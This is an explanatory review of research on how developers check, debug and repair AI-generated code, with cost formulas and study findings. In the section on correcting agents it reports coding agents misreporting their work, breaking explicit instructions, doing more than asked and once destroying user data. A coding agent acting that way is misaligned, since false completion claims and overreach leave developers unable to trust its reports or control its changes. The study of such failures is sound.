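This example applies that 44% acceptance rate to invented times. A developer spends two minutes writing a prompt, one minute waiting and four minutes checking the result. Each attempt takes seven minutes, so an accepted piece takes 7 ÷ 0.44, or about 15.9 minutes. If half of the accepted pieces need six minutes of repair, repair adds an average of three minutes per accepted piece, bringing the total to about 18.9 minutes. Using the assistant saves time on a piece that would take 30 minutes to write by hand, but takes longer than writing by hand if the piece would take ten. Checking alone takes about nine minutes per accepted piece, and more than half of that time goes to code the developer throws away.

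The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented case | Generations checked per one kept | Break-even time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.3 | 18.9 minutes |
| Checking takes 2 minutes instead of 4 | 2.3 | 14.4 minutes |
| Developer accepts 80% instead of 44% | 1.25 | 11.8 minutes |
| Average repair takes 6 minutes instead of 3 | 2.3 | 21.9 minutes |

When developers reject generated code, they lose the time they spent writing the prompt, waiting for the output and checking it. They reject better output less often, and it may also need less repair. This is one reason a result from early 2025 can't settle whether checking cancels the time saved by a tool from late 2026.

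The same reasoning can tell a developer when to give up. Another attempt is worth making if its cost is less than the chance of success multiplied by the time that success would save:

P + W + C < a × (H − R)

For the 30-minute piece, the expected saving is 0.44 × 27, or about 12 minutes, so a seven-minute attempt is worthwhile. But repeated failures may mean that the model can't do this job. If the chance of success has dropped to 20%, the expected saving is only 5.4 minutes, less than the attempt takes, and the developer should write the code by hand. The time already spent doesn't affect the calculation, though it may be hard to ignore after an hour of trying.

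Real work differs from this model in several ways. A developer may reject bad code at a glance and spend much longer on code that looks right, so checking times vary widely around the average. Waiting wastes little time if the developer can do something useful in the meantime, as is often possible with an agent. Developers also may not keep all of the code they accept. *Beyond Code Generation* cites an analysis of 6,000 coding-agent sessions in which 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in users' commits, the saved changes to a project. This matches the 44% above only by coincidence, because the earlier figure is a share of generations, not of code.

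The condition also leaves out faults that the developer misses, while Lijo's break-even calculation includes them. In the illustration, halving the checking time saves 4.5 minutes for each piece kept. One extra missed fault in every 30 pieces would cancel that saving if it took a little over two hours to fix later. The developer may not notice the lost time, because the repair comes weeks later and may fall to someone else.

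### When someone else does the checking

The METR trials counted only the time of the developer who wrote the change. On most shared projects another person reviews it, so a developer can save an hour while a colleague spends an extra hour reading.

Data from companies suggest that checking can cancel the time saved. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed work records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, comparing firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The number of issues resolved, a measure of finished work, did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

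Chen and Stratton conclude that review has become a bottleneck. Their design assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends, which is plausible, but they can't confirm it directly. They also tested whether issues had become bigger, which would hide an increase in output, and found no sign of this in the predicted time per issue.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found larger gains than Chen and Stratton, but the gains similarly shrank between writing code and releasing it. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers in their study increased their coding activity by up to 180% with AI tools, but started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases than developers without them. The researchers attributed the difference to the steps that people still carry out. The two studies' results may differ partly because they define users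 differently, since a firm that has adopted a tool also employs people who rarely use it.

Neither result means that checking uses up all the time saved. A 30% increase in releases is a substantial gain, and some of the extra code may have gone unreleased because nobody needed it. The studies are also hard to combine into one estimate because they measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 markers of productivity in the research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used about five. A tool can shorten the time to a first draft and lengthen the review of the same change, so measuring only one of these gives a misleading picture of how much time checking takes.

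## How do developers decide that generated code is right?

Developers rely mostly on quick checks. They look the code over, let the editor flag errors and run it. Fewer write tests or compare the output with an answer they already trust. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), an interview study, notes that researchers still lack a general theory of how people evaluate generated code. The evidence comes from close observation of small groups and from surveys, and the survey results differ widely on how common careful checking is.

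### A scale of checks

Suppose a developer wants a function that accepts a name only if it consists of two lowercase words joined by one underscore, such as "aa_bb". An assistant produces this Python code:

```python
import re

def is_word_pair(name):
    return bool(re.match(r"[a-z]+_[a-z]+", name))
```

The pattern in quotation marks matches one or more lowercase letters, an underscore, and one or more lowercase letters. It looks right, and the function returns True for "aa_bb", but it also returns True for "aa_bb_cc" because `re.match` only checks whether the text begins with the pattern.

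The table runs from shallow to semantic validation and shows how each check would fare on this function.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Does it find the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for expected keywords and control structures | A wrong approach or a missing piece | Whether the pieces do the right thing together | No, the pattern looks right |
| Compiling, or automatic analysis in the editor | Syntax errors, misspelt names, mismatched types | Wrong behaviour in valid code | No, the code is valid |
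| Running once on "aa_bb" | Crashes and missing libraries | Wrong answers | No, it runs without an error |
| Inspecting the output of that run | A wrong answer for that input | Faults on every other input | No, True is correct for "aa_bb" |
| Reading line by line | Faults on inputs that nobody thought to try | Faults in code the reader misunderstands | Yes, if the reader knows how `re.match` works |
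| Writing tests | Wrong answers on the chosen cases, now and after later changes | Cases the developer didn't think of | Yes, if a test includes extra text after the second word |
| Comparing with a known result | Wrong answers that look plausible | Faults that the comparison data don't trigger | Yes, if the trusted data include a name like "aa_bb_cc" |

The order is only approximate, because a check's value depends on how the developer carries it out. Suppose she tests "aa_bb", which the function should accept, and "aabb", "Aa_bb", "aa__bb" and "_bb", which it should reject. The function gets all five right, and the tests miss the fault, because none of the bad names has extra characters after a valid second word. Someone who knew how `re.match` works would find the fault by reading the code, and could fix it by changing `match` to `fullmatch`.

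### Scanning for what should be there

*Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022) provides early evidence on quick checks. The researchers watched 20 programmers, most of them from universities, use the Copilot of that time for 20 to 40 minutes while talking through what they were doing. The researchers distinguished two ways of working. In "acceleration", the programmer already knows what to write and uses Copilot to write it faster. In "exploration", the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses Copilot to find an approach.

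When accelerating, participants checked suggestions by "pattern matching", looking for the function calls, variable names and control structures, such as loops and branches, they expected. One participant immediately rejected a suggestion because it used a loop instead of a function that calls itself. Another rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds.

How much this kind of check reveals depends on what the programmer expects to see. One participant described comparing suggestions with a mental picture that ranged from the shape of the text to which methods the code should call, and in what order. A glance comes close to semantic validation when the picture is that detailed, but it can't reveal a mistake in the picture itself. A programmer who would have used `re.match` herself would find what she expected in the underscore function.

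Developers who only glance at the code can also miss a name that is almost right. Copilot suggested a call to `handshake()` in a project where the function was actually called `do_dh_handshake()`. The programmer checked whether the suggested function existed and corrected the name. Another participant said of a similar case, "I could have been fooled".

Participants checked more carefully when they were exploring. They read suggestions line by line, ran code, looked up documentation and relied on the editor's automatic analysis. To test a function meant to pair up neighbouring letters, one participant ran it on the text "helloworld". Another never ran his code, although the task came with a test case. He was writing in Rust, which has strict rules about types, and an analyser reported type errors as he worked. Such an analyser rules out many mistakes, but it could miss the same fault in a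 Rust version of the underscore function.

Some participants opened a panel of up to ten alternative suggestions and trusted a function call more if it appeared in several of them. This repetition is weak evidence that the call is right, because all the suggestions come from the same model and may repeat the same mistake.

Participants also spent much more time reading code during exploration than during acceleration, when running the code made up a larger share of their checking. One reason is that exploratory code was often too incomplete to run. Participants spent the most time running code in a task that produced a chart, rather than in the one that came with a test case. Barke and colleagues suspect this is because visual output is easy and exciting to inspect.

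Sarkar and Drosos (2025) found in *Vibe coding* that by 2025 developers were checking much larger changes by a similar kind of pattern matching. They analysed about eight and a half hours of video of four developers doing what the developers themselves called vibe coding. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy had introduced the term that February for telling an assistant what to build and accepting its changes without reading them.

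All four developers reviewed the code, though lightly. They jumped from point to point in what Sarkar and Drosos call "impressionistic scanning". They judged a change partly by the size of the green and red blocks in the diff, looked for the right function calls and names, and read the model's comments. One developer accepted many changes within two seconds because he could tell they were what he wanted.

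None of these signs would reveal the fault in the underscore function. The correct version is only four letters longer, so the change would look the same size. A comment saying the function accepts exactly two words would match the request even though the code does not.

Scanning worked as well as it did because these developers were experienced. They spotted calls to functions that didn't exist, compared names across files, and noticed when the assistant was writing code that a library could replace. They also learned the structure of the code as it grew, which made later changes easier to scan. A beginner might learn much less from scanning the same diffs.

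Sarkar and Drosos conclude that the developers mostly avoided trusting the assistant too much. They base this on what the developers did and said on video, which can't show how many faults remained in the finished programs. The developers were also performing for an audience, and one who skipped a test, saying "let's just wing it", might otherwise have run it.

### What scientists say they check

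A much larger set of accounts comes from scientists who write code for their research. In the summer of 2025, 527 of them, nearly all at US universities, each described one recent task they had used an AI tool for and how they decided the output was acceptable. Most used ChatGPT. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty sorted the 506 usable accounts by the types of checks described.

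| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting printed output or data | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Inspecting a chart or other visual output | 16.2% |
| Using domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Asking the AI tool to explain | 2.8% |
| Using automated tests | 2.8% |
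| Asking another person | 2.0% |
| Calculating by hand | 1.2% |
| Asking a different AI tool | 0.4% |

About half of the accounts (49.2%) mentioned a single check, and 43.7% mentioned more than one.

These figures are minimums, because the researchers counted only what people wrote. Someone who looked at a chart must have run the code that drew it, but this counted as running the code only if they said so. "I tested it" also counted as running the code unless the account clearly referred to a set of automated tests, so some people may have used automated tests without being counted as doing so. In the same sample, 28.7% said they generally used unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, at least about half the time.

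Running the code was the most common answer and the hardest to interpret, because it covers both shallow and semantic validation. For semantic validation, one respondent ran the code on two small data files made so that the right answer was easy to work out. Others did only shallow validation, watching for errors, and many didn't make clear which kind they meant.

How people checked code depended on the task. Running the code was the only check in 35% of accounts about debugging, compared with 21% for preparing data, 13% for statistical analysis and 12% for mathematical or scientific computing. Someone who asks for help with an error message naturally runs the code to see whether the message goes away. But a change can remove the message by altering a part of the program that was correct, and the accounts don't show how often this happened.

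Scientists who asked for mathematical code more often combined several checks. Some compared the output with published results or textbook examples, and one calculated a few values by hand to see whether the results were physically possible. Others checked for a property that the right answer must have. One respondent doing statistics, for example, checked whether a matrix was symmetric. Such a check can expose a wrong result even when nobody knows the right one, but a wrong result can also have the expected property.

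In just over half of the accounts about charts, respondents mentioned looking at the result. One respondent said of code for plots, "I probably accept it immediately".

One respondent admitted reading generated code less and relying more on running it as it became more complicated. Another usually reviewed code only after seeing whether it worked, and said this meant "frequently running untested code".

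### Professional developers report more checks

Surveys of software developers suggest more careful habits. In *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (2023), which covered 410 developers and mostly the autocomplete tools of the time, respondents said they often used these checks:

- a quick look at the code (74%)
- automatic analysis, such as a syntax checker (71%)
- running the code (69%)
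- examining its logic in depth (64%)
- consulting documentation (38%)

The less time respondents said a check took, the more common it tended to be. But examining the logic was only ten percentage points less common than a quick look, so many respondents must have reported doing both.

A more recent survey of 137 practitioners, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), found that 89.8% always or often verified generated code before using it. When asked how, 78.1% said they reviewed it by hand, 35.0% wrote additional tests, 32.8% had colleagues review it, and 27.7% rewrote code by hand.

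The share of practitioners using tests is more than twelve times the 2.8% among scientists, but the questions were very different. The practitioners picked the methods they generally used from a list, while the scientists described one task in their own words. A list reminds people of checks they might otherwise forget to mention, but may also lead them to tick checks they rarely do. Part of the gap is probably real, because software teams often already have tests and reviews, while many scientists work without either.

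Professionals may also change which checks they use when they know that a model wrote the code. Reviewers surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported about the same number of checks for pull requests by people and by AI, but 65.0% said they ran or inspected tests for complicated logic written by AI, compared with 52.1% when a person wrote it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 38% of developers relied on automated tests to check code written by agents, while 63% compared the output with the requirements.

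All of these figures are self-reported. When developers say they review code by hand, they could mean anything from a glance to an hour's work. Unlike a survey, eye-tracking like Tang and colleagues' can show the difference.

### Where the expected answer comes from

To tell whether an output is right, a developer needs some idea of what it should be. If that idea comes from the generated code or the model's explanation, a wrong output can pass the check.

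For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) showed 22 professionals at a software company analyses produced by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. Participants could see the code, a plain-English explanation, and tables of the data at each step. Most of the analyses contained an error, and a practice task had shown participants that errors were possible, so they were probably more alert than they would be at work.

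In 41 of 52 recorded attempts to verify an analysis, participants began by following what the AI had done. They noticed a possible problem 31 times before confirming an error, and in 17 of these cases they turned to the data or kept examining it.

Many participants found problems using knowledge from outside the analysis. One thought that 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot". Another saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. A third checked whether percentages added up to 100. In an analysis of Nivea products, participants looked at the original data and saw that the AI had left out those sold under the name "Nivea Men".

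The AI's explanation misled one participant. The task was to count the different products that were bought in November and later returned, but the AI had counted the total number of units. The participant looked at the original data, used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should be, and accepted the analysis when the result matched. The same could happen with the underscore function if the model's explanation says that it accepts "lowercase words joined by underscores". A developer who trusts that explanation will expect True for "aa_bb_cc" and see the function return it.

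O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty suggest that bringing in evidence from outside the exchange with the AI matters more than whether a check is formal. Running the code, looking at the output and asking the same tool for an explanation bring in no outside evidence. A hand calculation, an existing program that does the same job, or another person's review provides evidence that is at least partly independent. At most a fifth of the scientists' accounts mentioned consulting a reference, comparing with a known result, calculating by hand or asking another person.

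This distinction is useful, but it understates the value of running the code. A developer who already knows that the function should reject "aa_bb_cc" can find the fault by running it once on that input. Her expectation has to be independent of the generated code, but she can get it from the original requirements without involving anyone else.

The participants' backgrounds also affected where they looked. Gu and colleagues found that some software engineers went straight to the code, while people accustomed to large datasets often preferred the tables. One participant who had never used Python worked out how he would do the analysis in SQL, a language for querying databases, and compared those steps with the AI's. Several others who couldn't fully follow the code were less confident in their conclusions.

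### Experience, confidence and feeling productive

The scientists' accounts give little sign that more experienced programmers check more thoroughly. People who mentioned any of the five most common checks had about as much programming experience as those who didn't, and the number of checks was unrelated to experience (a correlation of −0.03, where 0 means no linear relationship). Experienced people may still have carried out the same checks better, by choosing a more revealing input or noticing a strange value, but short written accounts can't show this.

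Experience was more closely related to confidence. The scientists rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that they could have done the task without AI, that the tool could do it, and that they could judge the result. Confidence in doing the task alone rose with experience, while confidence in the tool stayed about the same. Those with less than about four years of experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while the rest tended to trust themselves more. So beginners may be using AI for work they couldn't do alone, which would also make the result harder for them to judge.

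People's confidence in their own evaluation of the output was not reliably linked to the checks they reported. Those who read the code rated their confidence at 4.27 on average, against 4.09 for everyone else, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Confidence was also almost uncorrelated with the number of checks (0.05). It correlated more strongly with confidence in the tool (0.33) and in doing the task alone (0.30).

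One explanation is that people who trust the tool feel less need to check its output. Another is that the accounts were too brief to capture everything people did, which would hide a real link between checking and confidence. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* can't settle which is right, and the researchers had no way to tell whether anyone's evaluation was correct. Still, a developer saying she is sure the code works is not good evidence that she checked it thoroughly.

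People were somewhat more confident when evaluating charts (4.32) than bug fixes (3.86), although many of them had checked the fixes only by running the code.

In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) used other answers from the same survey to examine which scientists felt most productive with AI. They expected these to be scientists with little programming experience and those who seldom used practices such as testing, code review and version control, which keeps a record of changes. Tests and reviews reveal faults in code, so someone who uses neither might notice fewer of the AI's mistakes and overestimate how much it helps.

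The results only weakly support this prediction. Of the 868 scientists surveyed, 623 answered enough questions about AI to receive a productivity score from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.9. Scores were slightly higher among people with less experience and among those who used fewer of these practices. In the statistical model, beginners who used more of the practices had lower scores, but there was almost no such difference among people with about ten years of experience. Experienced scientists may question generated code out of habit, even without formal tests or reviews.

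Together, experience and these practices explained only 4% of the variation in how productive scientists felt. The number of lines of generated code a person usually accepted at once explained nearly 10% on its own. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientists may judge their productivity by how much code they generate rather than how much they have validated.

Other explanations are possible. Beginners may really gain more from AI, for instance because it helps with work that would otherwise take them days. Some people accept long pieces of code only as a starting point and rewrite much of them later. The survey measured neither code quality nor time saved, so it can't show whether those who felt most productive were mistaken.

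### When a quick check is enough

A quick check is sometimes appropriate. If a scientist asks for a chart with blue bars instead of red ones, she can see whether the code did what she wanted by looking at the chart. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty make this point about cosmetic changes, and warn against assuming that people who check charts only by eye are careless. Formal tests take time to write and maintain, which may not be worthwhile for an analysis that someone runs a few times while exploring an idea. Someone who works with the same data repeatedly also has more chances to notice a mistake.

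The fault in the underscore function would also be harmless if the developer used it once to sort 30 of her own files and none had a three-word name. But if the function decided which names could enter a shared database, wrong entries could build up for months before anyone noticed.

An additional check saves time on average if

c < p × d × L

where c is the time the check takes, p is the chance that the code still contains a fault, d is the chance that the check would find it, and L is the time that the fault would cost if it went unnoticed. Suppose writing tests takes ten minutes, there is a 5% chance of a fault, and the tests would find it 80% of the time. The tests are worth writing if a missed fault would cost more than 10 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = 250 minutes, or a little over four hours. That is unlikely for the 30 files but quite possible for the database.

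These numbers are invented, and developers rarely know the real ones. A developer who misjudges how likely or how serious a fault is can have good reasons for choosing a quick check and still make the wrong choice. Some consequences are also hard to measure in minutes, such as when coding errors have forced scientists to retract published findings in healthcare and public policy.

Quick checks are harder to justify when wrong output can look right. A developer can check the colour of a chart's bars by looking at it, but the chart may not show that the code dropped some of the data before drawing them. When code prepares data, running without errors is little evidence that it is correct, yet this was the only check in about a fifth of the scientists' accounts of such tasks.

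Code can also become more important after someone has checked it. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, 79% of scientists published code from their research at least sometimes, and 36% said that others in their group reused their code most of the time or always. A glance may be enough when a developer uses a function to sort her own files, but she or a colleague would need to check it again before using it for a database.

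## How do developers repair faulty generated code?

Developers repair faulty generated code by editing it, prompting the model again, or deleting it and writing their own. In laboratory studies of early versions of Copilot, participants often struggled to debug code they hadn't written, and some preferred to start again. Developers who use coding agents mostly tell the agent what is wrong or discard the code, and seldom edit it by hand.

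### Debugging Copilot's code in the laboratory

The most detailed evidence on repair comes from the 2024 eye-tracking study by Tang and colleagues. The 28 participants, at least 24 of them students, had 5.5 years of programming experience on average, but 12 had only just finished an introductory Java course, and 20 had never used Copilot. Sample log entries in the paper date from autumn 2022, so the study probably used a version of Copilot about as old as the one Mozannar and colleagues tested.

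Participants had 20 minutes for each of three Java programs: a puzzle solver that finds the path across a grid with the lowest total, a calculator with buttons, and a system for managing a zoo. The researchers chose prompts that led Copilot to make typical mistakes, and gave everyone the same faulty code, which had 12 bugs across the three programs. In the zoo program, the code for creating a lion mistakenly set a feather colour. In the puzzle solver, Copilot had written the sample answers directly into the code instead of calculating them. Participants couldn't search the web, but they could use Copilot for the repairs.

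Participants mostly ran the program and looked at the output, about 7.5 times per task. Many added print statements, which display a value while the program runs. Participants used the debugger, which pauses the program so that they can inspect it step by step, only 2.4 times per task. The researchers suspect that participants didn't know the debugger well, so professionals might use it more.

In one of the two most common patterns in the recordings, participants' eyes moved back and forth between the code and the comments above it. The comments contained the prompts given to Copilot, so participants were probably checking whether the code did what the prompt described, which is semantic validation. A developer who uses chat or an agent may have to look for the prompt in another window, or may never see it if a colleague wrote it.

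Some participants gave up on editing. One threw out the calculator's whole layout and wrote a new one. Another spent a long time working out the details of the puzzle solver and said that next time he might delete everything and write it himself.

Copilot also generated much of the replacement code, so these repairs need checking too. It supplied an average of 363 characters per task, while participants typed 131. Some participants also had Copilot write comments explaining the faulty code.

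All the code in the study came from Copilot, so the researchers couldn't measure whether people repair human-written code differently and relied on interviews instead. Most participants described their usual debugging methods, but several said they concentrated on the logic because they trusted Copilot with syntax. One found generated code easier to debug in one respect, because he tended to repeat his mistakes when rereading his own code. Another missed being able to ask the author what the code was meant to do. Current assistants can answer that question, but their answers may also be wrong.

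### Does it help to know that a model wrote the code?

Fourteen participants didn't know beforehand that Copilot had written the code, and 11 of them never noticed, even though every session began with a short tutorial that covered Copilot. The code's appearance may have misled them, since 11 of all 28 participants praised its style and readability, and some said it was better than what people write.

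The table compares these 14 participants with the 14 the researchers had told. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the information had no effect.

| Average per participant | Told | Not told | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bugs fixed | 0.577 | 0.446 | 0.042 |
| Self-rated effort (NASA-TLX) | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |
| Seconds spent reading the instructions | 48.6 | 67.4 | 0.029 |
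| Searches and jumps through the code | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |

Participants who knew about Copilot fixed about 6.9 of the 12 bugs, compared with 5.4 for the others. They did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also reported more effort, which is consistent with their longer fixations. One explanation is that they followed the program's logic more thoroughly, which would fit their extra searches and jumps.

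The evidence for this is fairly weak. The groups were small, the p-values for bugs fixed and effort are only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers compared the groups on many measures, so some differences could be due to chance. No group received a different warning, and participants might have searched just as hard if told that a careless colleague wrote the code.

The researchers report that participants who knew about Copilot had a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments. This suggests that these participants paid more attention to the code relative to the prompts, but the researchers conclude the opposite.

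Tang and colleagues recommend labelling generated code, but participants disagreed about how labels would affect their workload. One expected to be more careful, while another expected to save effort by skipping repetitive code and checking only the logic. Labels would be less informative on a project where agents write almost everything.

### Why long blocks are hard to debug

*Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) found that people often underestimated how long a repair would take. The study's 24 participants, nearly all students, did one Python task with Copilot and another with an ordinary completion tool that suggests one word or symbol at a time. The average times were similar, at 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds without. Five participants failed to finish within 20 minutes with Copilot and two without it, a difference that could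 be due to chance.

In three of the five failures with Copilot, participants saw that the code was wrong but got stuck trying to fix it. One had to extract the links from a web page. Copilot suggested a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, which is very hard to get right for this job. A tool that parses the structure of web pages would have been a better solution. The participant tried to fix the pattern until time ran out, which kept him from looking for a better approach.

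Twelve participants tried to repair faulty code, and all of them found it difficult. One said he didn't know at first where the bugs might be because he hadn't written the code. Five of the twelve would attempt a repair only if the code was easy to read. Another seven said they would rewrite faulty code without trying to repair it.

Barke and colleagues saw similar problems in the same year. One participant never finished his task because Copilot's code opened a file in read-only mode, so the program failed when it tried to write to it. Another said that if Copilot was likely to make a mistake, she would "rather just get it wrong myself", because then she would understand the code.

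In the study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, three of the participants who finished the hardest task divided it into small parts and wrote a prompt for each, which gave them shorter pieces of code to understand and correct. They may also have been better programmers to begin with.

Current models make far fewer mistakes on tasks like these, so the failure counts no longer apply to them. But developers still have to understand unfamiliar code before they can safely edit it, and an agent can produce much more of it than Copilot did in 2022.

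### Editing, prompting again or rewriting

The cheapest way to repair a fault depends on how long it takes to find, how long the code would take to write by hand, and how likely the model is to fix it. In the terms of the break-even condition, the average costs are roughly:

- **editing:** F + E, the time to find the fault plus the time to change the code and test it
- **prompting again:** (P + W + C) ÷ q, the time to prompt, wait and check, divided by the chance q that an attempt succeeds
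- **rewriting:** H, the time to write the code by hand

The formula for prompting assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. The times in this table are invented.

| Fault | Edit | Prompt again | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong default value in a ten-line function | **3 min** | (1 + 1 + 2) ÷ 0.8 = 5 min | 8 min |
| Several tangled faults in the layout of a calculator | 30 min | (2 + 1 + 7) ÷ 0.4 = 25 min | **20 min** |
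| The same wrong assumption in 12 files | 45 min | (3 + 5 + 10) ÷ 0.75 = **24 min** | 180 min |

Editing takes the least effort when the fault is small and easy to find. It also leaves the rest of the code unchanged, so the developer doesn't need to check it all again. Rewriting makes sense when understanding the code would take longer than writing it. Developers can usually estimate how long writing will take, but finding a bug may take two minutes or a whole afternoon. The participants who got stuck in the 2022 study might have finished if they had set a time limit for debugging and started again when it ran out.

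Prompting again is attractive when a correction affects a lot of code, but the time it takes depends heavily on the chance of success. If that chance falls from 0.75 to 0.3 in the last example, prompting takes 60 minutes on average and editing by hand becomes faster. The new version may also break something that worked before, so the developer has to check more than the repair.

*Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) examines which follow-up prompts worked in 18 public accounts of people using AI, 13 of them about generating code. The founder of a design software company failed to get the interface he wanted with six written prompts. He then attached a sketch of the layout and got a satisfactory result within two more attempts. Another person had a bug that kept coming back until he asked for a test that would confirm the fix. A woman with no coding knowledge kept pasting in error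 messages and made no progress.

Sato argues that a follow-up prompt works better if it states a condition that the new code can meet or fail. "The total must include tax" is such a condition, while "it's still broken" is not. In one prompt log, a development manager sent nine messages in a row about a selection that kept disappearing from a list. Seven were brief reports that the problem remained, one described exactly when it happened, and the last confirmed that it was gone. The description came three messages before the end, so it isn't clear that it led to the fix.

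A clear condition doesn't guarantee a lasting repair either. One user told the model to store amounts of money as whole numbers. The next version did so, but a later one dropped the rule. In five of the 13 coding accounts, requests repeatedly broke other parts of the program. When the development manager asked for file icons, the file preview stopped working, and the repair to the preview removed the line numbers. People in four accounts eventually abandoned the project's code and started again. One did so three times because she couldn't read the code well enough to see what had broken. A user who can't read the code can't fix it by hand, so she can only prompt again or start over.

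These accounts are few and hand-picked, and most rely on users' recollections. The people who classified the prompts could see whether each one had worked, which may have influenced their judgement. Sato's explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a representative sample.

### How often developers correct agents

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs between January and September 2026. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The total rises to 50.2% when it includes the times they interrupted the agent while it was working. Pushback was especially common in user interface work, at 74%, perhaps because a wrong layout is easy to see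 but hard to describe.

The "correction" category includes developers who changed their minds about what they wanted, so these figures don't mean that half of the agents' work was faulty. The labels were also assigned by a language model, which matched human judges only 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They analysed 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, including 5,785 from the first release of SWE-chat. A language model searched for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and a second pass removed those without enough evidence in the conversation. This left 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers checked a sample of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

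By this count, there were 0.13 episodes per turn when developers used an agent inside an editor and 0.05 when they used one from the command line. The rate in SWE-chat is much higher, partly because it counts instances of pushback rather than episodes. If a developer reports the same bug five times, that can be five instances of pushback but only one episode.

### What developers correct

The table shows what went wrong in the episodes, with an example of each problem. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels.

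| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Added endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared a feature complete although a database column was missing |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
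| Misdiagnosed a problem | 11.6% | Blamed old settings for errors in the current code |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Changed the shape of the slides when asked why one was landscape |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% | Used a command separator that the system didn't support |

Faulty code appeared in fewer than a fifth of the episodes. Developers more often corrected an agent for breaking an instruction or misunderstanding the request. The true share of faulty code is probably higher, because developers can fix small bugs in the editor without mentioning them in the conversation.

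The number of episodes per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The share of episodes involving faulty code also fell, while broken instructions and misreported work made up a growing share. A false report may lead a developer to stop checking too early. In the example of the missing column, the developer had asked the agent to verify every item, and the agent answered that all ten were complete, but the feature failed as soon as the developer tried it.

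In 90.5% of episodes, the only visible consequences were the developer's effort and loss of trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, including one in which the agent's changes to a login system destroyed user data. The researchers didn't measure how long the corrections took, so an effort-only episode could have taken one short message or a whole afternoon.

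Only 9.3% of episodes have a resolution visible in the conversation, probably because developers report failures more often than they confirm successes. In 91.5% of these resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The agent corrected itself in 3.0%, and the developer took over in 5.5%. An episode entered the data only if a developer objected, so the analysis left out most mistakes that agents fixed before anyone complained. The 3.0% therefore doesn't measure how often agents notice their own mistakes.

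Developers took over the repair most often when the agent had done more than they asked (13.3% of resolved cases). Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining to the agent which changes to reverse.

### How much agent-written code survives

Baumann and colleagues also traced what happened to each line the agents wrote. They compared the agent's edits with the code that the developer finally committed, and left out sessions in which the developer wrote all the committed code. The figures are:

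- 59.4% of the agents' lines survived into a commit.
- The agent itself replaced 8.1%, typically after the developer asked for something different.
- The developer deleted 29.8% or left them out of the commit.
- The remaining 2.7% or so are lines that the developer changed directly.

By this measure, developers discarded about eleven lines for every one they edited. Some of the discarded code may have worked, such as a temporary script or a finished experiment. The researchers checked 100 deletions to see whether developers had moved the code elsewhere, and in 92 cases they found no similar code in the commit.

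Code can also survive without being good. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents both contributed. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent may have done better work in the first kind of session, or developers may have checked it less closely. Developers pushed back about equally often in both kinds, so they weren't simply accepting everything.

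The first release of *SWE-chat* (April 2026), cited in *Beyond Code Generation*, reported a survival rate of 44%. Better agents may explain part of the rise to 59.4%, but the dataset also grew from 205 projects to 707, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. Both survival rates may be too high, because a developer who abandons an agent's work completely may never commit the log of that session.

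Sessions in which people and agents both wrote code took a median of 5.5 minutes per 100 committed lines, compared with 10.7 minutes when the agent wrote nearly everything. Some editing by hand may save time overall, but the tasks may have differed, and the measured times left out much of the work because they excluded any pause of more than two minutes in which neither the developer nor the agent did anything. A developer who spent five minutes reading a diff before asking for a correction would appear to have spent no time on it.

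## How mentally demanding is checking?

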